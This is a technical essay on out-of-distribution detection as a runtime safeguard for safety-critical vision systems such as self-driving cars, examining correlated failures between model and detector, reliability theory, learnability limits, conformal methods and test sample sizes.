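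Results for large image models without such names are mixed. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) tested detectors on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images. They report that most existing methods performed poorly on SSB-hard in a version of the benchmark that also treats altered familiar images as familiar. Their own method had an AUROC 3.37 points higher there than the next best.

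One method divides an image into parts, classifies each part and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training data. In one example, an image shows a dog and a shark, and only the dog is a familiar class. An ordinary classifier relied mainly on the dog and gave its answer 52.9% confidence. Combining the predictions for the separate parts reduced the confidence to 20.8%.

Near-OOD images produced familiar combinations more often than far-OOD images did, because they share parts with familiar objects. The method therefore has fewer unfamiliar combinations to detect when a novel object closely resembles a known one. A road scene with one strange object among many ordinary ones poses a similar problem.

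### Measuring near-OOD detection on the road

ImageNet miss rates do not apply directly to a car that must brake for obstacles, because most of the benchmark's photographs have one main subject, while an obstacle may occupy a tiny part of a road scene. Shin and Kim leave extending their method to object detection for future work.

A detector's score also depends on whether it counts pixels or obstacles. Suppose a camera image contains a fallen pallet that covers 10,000 pixels and four bricks that cover 100 pixels each. A detector that flags only the pallet finds 96% of the obstacle pixels but only one of the five obstacles. A safety case needs the count of obstacles, because a car can hit any of them.

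To test whether a detector catches near-OOD hazards, a developer would first use ordinary driving to set its threshold at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the car. People who had not built the detector would then choose objects that resemble familiar ones and could occur in the car's operational design domain (ODD). These objects might include a person in a reflective cape, a child on a balance bike and a tyre lying flat on dark asphalt. If the developer had used any tyres to fit or tune the detector, the test would have to exclude all tyres.

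The test would count encounters with whole objects, and only those in which the car would do something dangerous without an alarm. For each kind of object $k$, the miss rate is

$$m_k = \frac{\text{dangerous encounters with } k \text{ that raise no alarm}}{\text{all dangerous encounters with } k} .$$

The developer should report the miss rate $m_k$ separately for each kind of object. Suppose the test covers ten kinds, with 20 dangerous encounters for each. A detector that catches every encounter with eight kinds and none with the other two has an average miss rate of 20%, but it gives no protection against two of the ten hazards.

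The test also needs familiar objects filmed in the same places and weather as the novel ones. If all the novel objects appeared on one test track on a cloudy day, a detector could score well by reacting to the track or the clouds. If both groups were filmed under the same conditions, a detector that reacted to the setting would also raise alarms for ordinary pedestrians, and the problem would show up in its false-alarm rate.

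## Do the model and its detector fail on the same inputs?

The road test just described counts only encounters in which the car would act dangerously if no alarm were raised, whereas image benchmarks count every novel image. A developer who has only a benchmark miss rate might multiply it by the model's failure rate to estimate the risk. That calculation assumes the detector is no more likely to miss an input when the model gets it wrong.

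### Multiplying the two failure rates

A novel input leads to an unsafe output if the model is dangerously wrong and the detector raises no alarm. The probability of both is

$$P(\text{wrong and missed}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Suppose the model is dangerously wrong on 20% of novel inputs and the detector misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, the detector also misses 10% of the dangerous errors, and 2% of novel inputs lead to unsafe outputs. If every missed input is one that the model gets wrong, the detector misses half of the dangerous errors, and the figure is 10%. For 1,000 novel inputs, the counts are:

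| Overlap | Dangerous errors caught | Dangerous errors missed | Harmless inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent failures | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| Full | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The detector misses 100 inputs in every row, so its overall miss rate can't distinguish between the rows. The risk formula given earlier avoids the mistake because its $m$ is the miss rate on harmful inputs, but the developer then has to measure that rate.

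The possible error grows as the model and the detector improve. If their failure rates are $p$ and $q$, the true rate of unsafe outputs can be up to $1/\max(p,q)$ times the product $pq$, which is a factor of 5 in the example. If each failed on 1% of novel inputs, the product would be one in 10,000, but the true rate could be as high as one in 100.

Failures can overlap even if the model and the detector share nothing. Suppose 80% of novel inputs look plainly strange, and the other 20% closely resemble something familiar. The model is dangerously wrong on 5% of the strange inputs and 80% of the lookalikes, and the detector misses 2% and 42%. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%. But even if the failures are independent within each group, the rate of unsafe outputs is

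$$0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.80 \times 0.42 = 0.068,$$

or 6.8%, more than three times the product. The lookalikes are hard for both.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same effect in conventional software. They call each of two redundant systems a channel. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulty of a randomly chosen input for each channel, the probability that both fail is

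$$p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.048. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. They add that a second channel may still reduce failures considerably, but that nobody can calculate the reduction from the two failure rates alone.

### What the model never learned

A detector that uses the guarded model's own features may also fail on the same inputs because it shares those features. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of familiar images correctly. Its features for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

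The network could learn to separate cats from vehicles without learning how cats differ from dogs. A detector that scores the network's features computes $s(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $g$ is the scoring function. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they get the same score whatever $g$ is. The softmax and energy scores have this limitation too, because they use the logits, which the network computes from the features.

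If a dog's features fall among those of cats, the model is likely to label it "cat", and the detector accepts it for the same reason.

To estimate how much information larger networks lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and novel features. An ordinary detector never has such examples of both. They tested the oracle on held-out features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. One of the novel sets, ImageNet-OOD, contains objects from a larger edition of ImageNet that are outside the 1,000 familiar classes. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the more challenging novel images from the familiar ones.

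The oracle's remaining error is better understood as an estimate of the lowest error possible for any detector that uses those features, although Li and colleagues treat it as irreducible. The estimate could be too high, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. It could also be too low, because the oracle trains and tests on the same novel dataset and may partly learn to recognise that dataset, as Lee and Kang's linear rule did.

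Detectors also miss novelties that the features do capture. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to help choose which feature directions to keep, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best choice for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like can't make this choice in advance.

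### Confident errors on novel inputs

Detectors based on the model's confidence fail when the model confidently gives a novel object a familiar label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many clear photographs of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. A much larger network trained on ImageNet was similarly confident about images of striped patterns. Across 14 networks and three datasets of novel images, detectors using the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of the novel images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

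The model has no correct label to give for new classes like these, so it also mislabels every image the detector misses. But a wrong label is not necessarily dangerous. A car that mistakes a mobility scooter for a bicycle will probably still brake, but one that mistakes it for a shadow may not. Li and colleagues do not separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones, so their miss rates do not give the rate of unsafe outputs.

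Their language experiment illustrates the difference. They took a model trained on text from many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. Detectors that used the model's outputs missed at least 95% of these pairs. But the pairs involve the same kind of question as the training text, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

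Using the model's outputs can also help, because a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A softmax detector may therefore catch a larger share of the model's errors than of novel inputs in general. The model and the detector would then fail on the same input less often than if their failures were independent.

The runway tests by Dario and colleagues provide some evidence of both patterns. Their error monitor checks the network's final-layer values. Combining their figures for how often the model was wrong with the shares of wrong and correct answers that the monitor rejected gives the actual overlap:

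| Images | Model wrong | Monitor raised no alarm | Product of the two | Wrong with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 90% | 18% | 16% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 83% | 24% | 21% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 62% | 72% | 45% | 49% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 87% | 71% | 77% |

The overlap was smaller than the product on ordinary and foggy images and larger under heavy blur and noise, but the differences were modest. Under heavy defocus blur, for example, complete overlap would have given 62%, and the observed 49% is much closer to the product. However, the monitor accepted at least 72% of the images in every row, so even complete overlap could not have made the true rate more than about 1.4 times the product. The factor could be far larger with a good model and a good detector, and these tests provide little evidence of how much their failures would overlap.

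### Attempts to repair the detector

Li and colleagues argue that the common remedies, such as combining two scores, do not solve the underlying problem. They found that adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

Yang and colleagues, who developed the CORE detector, are more optimistic. They split a network's feature vector $z$ into a part that lies along the classifier's weight vector $w$ for the predicted class, and a remainder at right angles to it:

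$$z = z_{\parallel} + z_{\perp}, \qquad z_{\parallel} = \frac{z \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

CORE measures whether $z_{\perp}$ points in the usual direction for that class, and adds the result to the energy score. In two tests, Yang and colleagues report correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the two scores, compared with 0.75 between the components of a rival method. They conclude that the two scores' failures are approximately independent.

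Correlations of this size can still matter. If failures with rates of 20% and 10% had a correlation of 0.3, they would coincide on 5.6% of inputs, instead of the 2% they would if independent. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between two detection scores, not the overlap between a detector's misses and the model's errors. Both scores are computed from the same feature vector, so if a dog's features match a cat's, the two animals get the same pair of scores.

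Another common suggestion is to treat disagreement within an ensemble of models as a sign that an input is novel. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which familiar label applies, and that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though novel inputs still exist. They tested the argument on a single network, estimating only the uncertainty in its last layer, and detection got worse with more training data. However, the test kept the network's features fixed, while separately trained networks might learn different ones. In the gridworld experiment by Eilers and colleagues, separately trained agents did tend to disagree near an unfamiliar obstacle.

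In outlier exposure, the developer also trains the model on unrelated images and rewards low-confidence predictions on them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, but lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or newly collected images of familiar classes. On such images, outlier exposure could reduce the share of errors that the detector misses and still increase the number of unsafe outputs, because the model makes more errors.

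A developer can instead give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger networks have more informative features, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data. The best ordinary detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

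A generative model, which learns how likely each image is, does not depend on the guarded classifier's features, but it can fail for other reasons. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel values from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns low likelihood to values far from 0 in either direction, so it flags low values as novel even though novel values are usually high. Its AUROC is 0.855, compared with 0.921 for a detector that treats higher values as more novel, although that detector is useless as a model of the familiar data.

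Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. The model often reconstructed textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, and it failed badly at detecting them as unfamiliar. SMIRK's autoencoder relies on the assumption that a network will reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly.

They first recommend deciding whether the system should detect a change or cope with it. For mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, they suggest that a robust model may be better than an alarm. They consider broad pretraining helpful but insufficient. An extra class can work if its examples represent the inputs the system will receive, but they think this is often unrealistic and mention autonomous driving as a difficult case. For the longer term, they call for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input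 comes from a different distribution.

### Why a "possibly perfect" channel is different

Safety engineers can avoid estimating the overlap if the second channel is unusually simple. Littlewood and Rushby developed this method after one of them helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main channel there has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and hard-wired, and either channel can shut down the reactor.

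Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never have a critical failure, however long it operated. Nobody can be certain of this, so the assessor assigns a probability $P_B$ that the backup is imperfect. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. If $P_A$ is the main channel's probability of failure and $C$ is an allowance for causes that could defeat both channels, the probability that the whole system fails on a demand is at most approximately

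$$C + P_A \times P_B .$$

The multiplication is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole channel. A difficult input makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the backup is perfect. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is two failures in 100,000 demands.

A learned detector does not qualify, because a single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection. A detector that missed a quarter of NINCO is certainly imperfect, so $P_B = 1$ and the bound becomes $C + P_A$. This gives the detector no credit, which is also how Kläs and colleagues treat it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but current detectors fall far short of that standard too.

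A simple check, such as whether a drone is above 50 m, could plausibly be perfect, but even a perfect height check may not reliably predict the model's errors. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers should describe the link between height and errors by its reliability, because the link holds better in some situations than in others.

They illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the reset it triggered blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

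When one channel performs the task and the other only monitors it, Littlewood and Rushby replace $C$ with a term for failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor. A monitor that uses the features of the network it monitors shares nearly all of that network. Many of the most important failures would therefore count towards the shared term, which a better monitor does not reduce.

Designers can also create a shared failure when they try to suppress false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped after the tanks feeding them ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. A developer who suppressed an OOD detector's alarms whenever the model was confident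 would create a similar dependence.

### Guards without machine learning

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) apply similar reasoning to machine learning in safety case templates they wrote for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their monitor template surrounds a learned sensor with three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions differ from those the system was built for, a health guard checks whether the model is behaving stably, and a behaviour guard checks whether the system's inputs and outputs stay within permitted limits.

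Bloomfield and colleagues confine machine learning to the sensor in their example. The safety case requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and learned guards might be impossible to verify. A photocell that detects poor light meets this standard easily. But they expect subtle changes in the environment to be harder to detect, and one of the detectors they suggest for such changes is itself learned.

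In that example, the network outputs a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 along with its prediction $P$. During training, the loss function uses

$$c\,P + (1-c)\,T,$$

where $T$ is the correct answer, and adds a penalty for low confidence. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.3. With $c = 1$, the loss function uses 0.3, but with $c = 0.2$ it uses 0.86. The network therefore learns to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

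Bloomfield and colleagues doubt this measure is diverse enough on its own, because it is part of the model's prediction. They suggest adding a health guard that randomly changes the parts of an input that most influence the prediction and counts how often the prediction stays the same. They warn that this guard can't replace the environment guard, because a model may give the same answer to many similar novel inputs. A dog whose features lie well inside the region for cats might still be classified as a cat after every change.

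The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety case. One is that the sensor and guard may not be independent enough, because both rely on a system such as GPS or because the same kinds of situations are difficult for both. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using different types of input data and separate computers, or justifying a level of dependence and accounting for it in the confidence calculation. Another defeater is evidence that the guard has missed something, which would apply to every OOD detector discussed so far.

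### Detectors with their own sensor or encoder

Supporters of runtime detection can reply that these objections mostly concern detectors built into the guarded model. A developer could instead use a separate pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into features. An encoder that had learned to tell dogs from cats would not share the blind spot of the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier.

The reply is right about that source of overlap, and the runway tests give it some support. The OOD monitor there used simple image properties and nothing from the network it monitored. On ordinary images and on those with the heaviest frosted blur, it rejected wrong and correct answers at similar rates, so its misses within each set were almost independent of the model's errors. But at the mildest level of blur it missed most of the model's errors, so its independence there was of little use.

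A separate encoder would still receive the same image. If tape covers the lens or darkness hides a pedestrian, neither network has the information it needs. A different sensor would help in these cases. SMIRK's radar, for example, can detect an object that its camera model fails to recognise. SMIRK's autoencoder never examines a pedestrian that the camera model has missed, so it also fails whenever the model misses one.

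Different sensors can also perform poorly on the same objects. A tyre lying flat on dark asphalt has little contrast in a camera image and may also reflect radar weakly. Separate development makes shared failures less likely, but the software experiments that Littlewood and Rushby cite show that it does not guarantee independent failures.

To measure the overlap in failures, a developer would run the model and the detector on the same novel inputs and record for each whether the model was dangerously wrong and whether the detector raised an alarm. Running this test on two detectors, one that uses the model's features and one that has its own encoder or sensor, would show how much the separation helps. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report such a comparison.

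The results could change which detector a developer chooses. Suppose the model is again dangerously wrong on 20% of novel inputs. A detector that uses the model's features misses 10% of novel inputs but half of the dangerous errors, so 10% of novel inputs lead to unsafe outputs. A detector with its own radar misses 15% of novel inputs and 15% of the dangerous errors, so 3% of novel inputs lead to unsafe outputs. A benchmark that counted only missed novel inputs would rank the radar detector lower.

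## Can a detection rate be established for inputs nobody has sampled?

To choose between the camera-based detector and the one with its own radar, a developer must test both on novel inputs. Some are easy to collect, but the detection rates measured on them apply only to that collection. A safety case requires the rate for the novel inputs the system will meet in operation.

The two can differ greatly because a detection rate is an average. Suppose kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all novel inputs and raises an alarm with probability $d_k$. The overall detection rate is then

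$$d = \sum_k w_k\, d_k .$$

In Lee and Kang's tests, the best pairing of network and detector caught 99% of the unfamiliar plants and 51% of the inputs in SSB-hard. Its overall detection rate would be 94% if nine in ten novel inputs were like the plants and the rest were like SSB-hard, and 56% if those proportions were reversed. The stop-sign bound by Kläs and colleagues requires the detection rate $d$ for German roads, where nobody has a complete list of the kinds of novel input or knows their proportions.

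### A ceiling on the detection rate

Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs, $Q$ the distribution of novel ones, and $R$ the set of inputs that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is $P(R)$ and the detection rate is $Q(R)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A\, \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert .$$

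Since $R$ is one of those sets, $Q(R) - P(R)$ cannot exceed this distance, and therefore

$$Q(R) \le P(R) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose a detector can only distinguish three shapes of figure. The familiar inputs are ordinary pedestrians and the novel ones are workers crouching in the road:

| Shape | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 80% | 10% |
| Bent | 15% | 40% |
| Low | 5% | 50% |

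The two distributions differ most on the set of bent and low figures, which contains 20% of familiar inputs and 90% of novel ones, so the distance is 0.70. A detector that raises an alarm for both shapes catches 90% of novel inputs, which equals the ceiling of 20% + 70%. If the developer can tolerate only 5% false alarms, the ceiling falls to 75%, but the best available detector raises an alarm only for low figures and catches 50% of novel inputs.

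A developer can measure $P(R)$ with familiar data, but can't calculate the distance without knowing $Q$. The bound is also an upper limit on the detection rate, so it can rule out a claimed rate but can't establish the minimum rate that a safety case needs.

Even a large distance does not ensure detection. Suppose a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty road. If that picture had a probability of 0.001 in normal driving, it now has a probability of 1, so the distance is 0.999 and the bound no longer limits the detection rate. But a detector that scores one image at a time will accept every copy, because the picture is familiar. Comparing successive images would reveal the fault immediately, but someone would have to anticipate frozen cameras to add that check.

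### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector of this kind can perform better than chance on every novel distribution. They assumed that the detector knows the familiar distribution perfectly, so the result does not depend on limited training data. They also assumed that different images often share the same score.

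The proof constructs a novel distribution of images with the same distribution of scores as the original. Suppose photographs of red and blue cars receive equal scores. If every blue car became red, the distribution of images would change but the distribution of scores would not. The detector would raise alarms as often as before at any threshold.

This example also shows the theorem's limits. For each detector, some undetectable distribution exists, but it may never occur on a road, the model may handle it well, or another detector might detect it. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that covers every novel distribution, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to specify which ones matter.

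Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about novel inputs that could never come from the familiar distribution. A perfect model of the familiar data would give all such inputs a probability of zero and so detect them all. They think most standard pairs of image collections are of this kind, and they attribute detectors' failures on these pairs to errors in the learned model. One such model, trained on pictures of clothing, assigned higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothes.

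Developers have to learn the familiar distribution from a finite sample. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked how well any algorithm could detect novel inputs under this constraint, and they gave a fuller answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Roughly, they call detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar examples gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the sample grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

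If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can follow any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that it can remain unlearnable even if they never overlap. Without overlap, detection by standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

A detection rate is hard to establish for unsampled inputs because a finite sample has gaps, and we can't tell from the sample alone whether an input that falls in a gap is novel. Suppose a drone's training images come from heights of 20, 30 and 40 m. An image from 35 m might be novel, or it might be a familiar one that the sample happened to leave out.

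A digital camera can produce only a finite number of distinct images, so the exception technically applies. But even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images, or about $10^{30}$. A guarantee based only on this finite number would presumably require far more images than anyone could collect.

The more useful exceptions restrict the distributions. If the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single detector can come close to the best possible performance on both the familiar data and every novel distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues argue that detection is learnable for images when the novel images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

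Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a weaker definition of learnability, in which the necessary sample size can depend on the unknown distributions. Under this definition, detection is still not always learnable, even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. It is learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates them, or if the probability density of either group changes gradually enough. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can fix the sample size in advance.

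When the gap is known, the detector accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. No novel input can lie that close to a familiar one, so the miss rate is zero, and collecting more examples only reduces false alarms.

This is the strongest guarantee available to supporters of runtime detection, but it needs a great deal of data. Suppose the familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times $\tau$. Each training example covers a ball of radius $\tau$, so covering the cube would take at least 3.9 billion examples. Familiar images may occupy a much smaller region of their feature space, which would reduce the number needed, but network features often have hundreds of dimensions.

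The developer also has to justify the gap. Near-OOD hazards may leave no gap, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' small classifier. To show that every future hazard will lie at least $\tau$ away, the developer would need to know something about hazards nobody has sampled.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee that needs no novel data. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) applies one such method, conformal anomaly detection, to a simulated emergency-braking system. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second component decides how hard to brake. The training images contained little or no rain. In one simulation with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 m and the car crashed.

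The basic method has five steps:

1. Shuffle the familiar images and divide them into a training set and a calibration set. The study used 8,160 and 2,040 images.
2. Use the training set to train a network that scores how strange an image is. One version in the study uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Another maps familiar images close to a central point and measures the distance from it.
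3. Score every calibration image.
4. For each new image, calculate a p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as strange.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold.

If 51 of the 2,040 calibration images score at least as strange as a new image, the new image's p-value is 2.5%. A detector with a threshold of 5% raises an alarm.

The guarantee assumes that a familiar new image comes from the same source as the 2,040 calibration images. It is then equally likely to take any place when all 2,041 are ranked by strangeness. The detector raises an alarm if the new image is among the 102 strangest, so the probability of a false alarm is 102/2,041, just under 5%, however badly the network scores strangeness.

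This calculation doesn't use novel images, so it doesn't measure how often the detector misses them. If a developer replaced the network with a random-number generator, the false-alarm rate would still be about 5%, as guaranteed, but the detector would miss about 95% of novel images.

Cai and Koutsoukos combine several p-values, usually ten to twenty, because single images produced too many false alarms. If the p-values are $p_1, \dots, p_N$, they compute

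$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon ,$$

which becomes large when many of the p-values are small. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5 and one of 0.64 a factor of 0.625. Ten of the former multiply to almost 10 million, and ten of the latter to about 0.009.

Combining p-values in this way loses the original guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values, which come from successive camera frames or several reconstructions of the same frame, are not independent. They chose the final alarm thresholds by searching for settings that gave few false alarms and quick detection.

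Cai and Koutsoukos report results for 200 simulated drives, 92 of which had more rain than the training data. With some settings, the detectors missed none of the 92 and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. With others, chosen to avoid any false alarms, they missed at most two of the 92. This is good evidence that the detectors respond to heavy simulated rain. However, the researchers apparently tuned the thresholds on the same drives, and the results might be very different for an unfamiliar object on a dry road.

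### How many novel inputs a test needs

If a detector has miss rate $m$, it catches all of $n$ independent novel inputs with probability $(1-m)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $m$ or more at 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} .$$

With no misses, 299 inputs support a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 support one below 0.1%. With one miss, it takes 473 inputs to support a rate below 1%. The 92 rainy drives would support a miss rate below about 3.2% if they were independent and had not been used to choose the thresholds.

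The inputs have to be independent encounters. A car that takes ten images a second while approaching a tyre for three seconds records 30 images of the same tyre, and if the detector misses the tyre in the first image, it will probably miss it in most of the others.

The same problem arises with kinds of object. Suppose a developer records 300 encounters with each of ten kinds of novel object, and the detector catches all 3,000. This is strong evidence about those ten kinds, but for other kinds it is closer to a sample of ten. Even if the ten kinds were chosen at random, the detector could fail completely on up to 26% of all kinds, at 95% confidence.

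These samples are not especially large, and a weaker claim needs far fewer inputs. The stop-sign example required a learned detector to have a 60% detection rate. Even at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues require, 19 inputs would be enough to establish that rate if the detector caught them all. The obstacle is that these inputs would have to be a random sample of everything unexpected that the cars will meet.

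### A representative sample could test the model

A developer who obtained a sample of these inputs could run the model on them directly. If the model handled them safely, the developer would have the missing test evidence and would not need the detector. If the model failed, the developer could retrain it and test it on a fresh sample. Without a sample, the developer has no detection rate to put in the safety case. A detection rate can therefore be established only when the tests it was supposed to replace can also be run.

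Supporters can reply that retraining does not always help. In dense fog, a camera may record too little information for any model to find a pedestrian. A detector with a measured miss rate would then be a sensible safeguard, but in this case the developer has sampled the hazard and tested the system's response to it.

The developer would not need a separate detection rate, because it could test the model and detector together. Suppose the model is dangerously wrong on a tenth of novel inputs. The developer would need about 2,990 novel inputs to find 299 dangerous errors on which to test the detector. If the detector caught all 299, its miss rate on dangerous errors would be below 1%, so fewer than about one novel input in 1,000 would lead to an unflagged dangerous error. Running the model and detector together on the same 2,990 inputs would support that figure directly, using the ordinary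 calculation for a held-out test.

### Stand-ins for the missing sample

Supporters try to estimate a detection rate without sampling future hazards in several ways. One is to leave some known classes out of training and treat them as novel. A car maker could train a model and detector without cyclists, wheelchair users or dogs, then count how many of them the detector flags.

This rate applies on the road only if the hidden classes resemble a random sample of the hazards that cars will meet later. There is little reason to expect this, since people can only hide classes they have already named. Lee and Kang's results on held-out datasets also suggest that a detector's success on some novel inputs is a poor guide to its success on others.

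*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), an early attempt to make such tests more realistic, reports that the performance of the detectors of the time quickly fell toward random guessing as the images became more realistic. Detectors have improved since then, but test results still depend heavily on the choice of stand-ins.

The developer will probably want the finished car to recognise cyclists. The deployed model will then have trained on the classes hidden in the test, so its features and detector may behave differently from the ones tested.

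Alternatively, the developer could restrict the claim to a list of novelties, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The list might contain heavy rain, glare, fallen cargo and animals. This avoids having to estimate how common each one is, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component:

$$Q(R) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(R) \ge \min_k Q_k(R),$$

where $Q_k$ is the distribution of novelties of kind $k$. If the detector catches 299 independent examples of each of ten kinds, the developer can claim a miss rate below 1% for any mixture of the ten. This takes 2,990 examples in total.

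Here the developer has to assume that the list is complete, or that some other measure covers whatever it omits. The examples of each kind also have to be representative. A detector that catches cardboard boxes and pallets may miss a grey pipe, although all three are fallen cargo. Once a hazard is on the list, the developer can test the model on it, so the restricted claim no longer makes up for gaps in the tests.

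### Estimating misses from vehicles in operation

Vehicles on the road will eventually meet some of the hazards that nobody listed, and their records could provide a sample of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method for estimating a component's reliability from such data. The component can run in "shadow mode", processing real inputs without its outputs controlling the vehicle.

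Their method divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and counts successes $r$ and failures $s$ separately for each. The estimated success rate and the remaining uncertainty are

$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W},$$

where $a$ is an initial guess at the success rate and $W$, here 2, sets how much weight the guess has. If the system is 80% sure that it was in one situation and 20% sure that it was in another, the method adds 0.8 of a success or failure to the first count and 0.2 to the second.

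Herd and colleagues tried this in a simulation and on labelled images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, but not on data from a working fleet. An object-detection network found 65% of the people in the images overall. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{5 + 0.5 \times 2}{22 + 2} = 0.25,$$

with an uncertainty of 0.083. The overall figure had concealed a condition in which the network missed most people, and the separate estimate also shows how little evidence there was about it.

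These figures describe how often the network fails to find people. A developer could adapt the method to an OOD detector by counting each of the model's dangerous errors as a success if it raised an alarm and a failure if it did not. For a situation with no data, however, $r$ and $s$ are zero, so $E$ equals the initial guess $a$ and $u$ equals 1. A hazard that nobody anticipated would not even have its own situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate cannot account for scenarios that nobody has encountered or imagined.

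The developer would also need a way to find the misses. In BDD100K, people had already marked the pedestrians, so comparing the network's output with the labels shows each one it missed. In a fleet, a dangerous error without an alarm may leave no record unless a driver brakes or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. If engineers only review images that raised alarms, they will never find a miss. They would also have to review a random sample of the other images. If one input in 10,000 would lead to harm, finding 299 such inputs would take about three million reviews.

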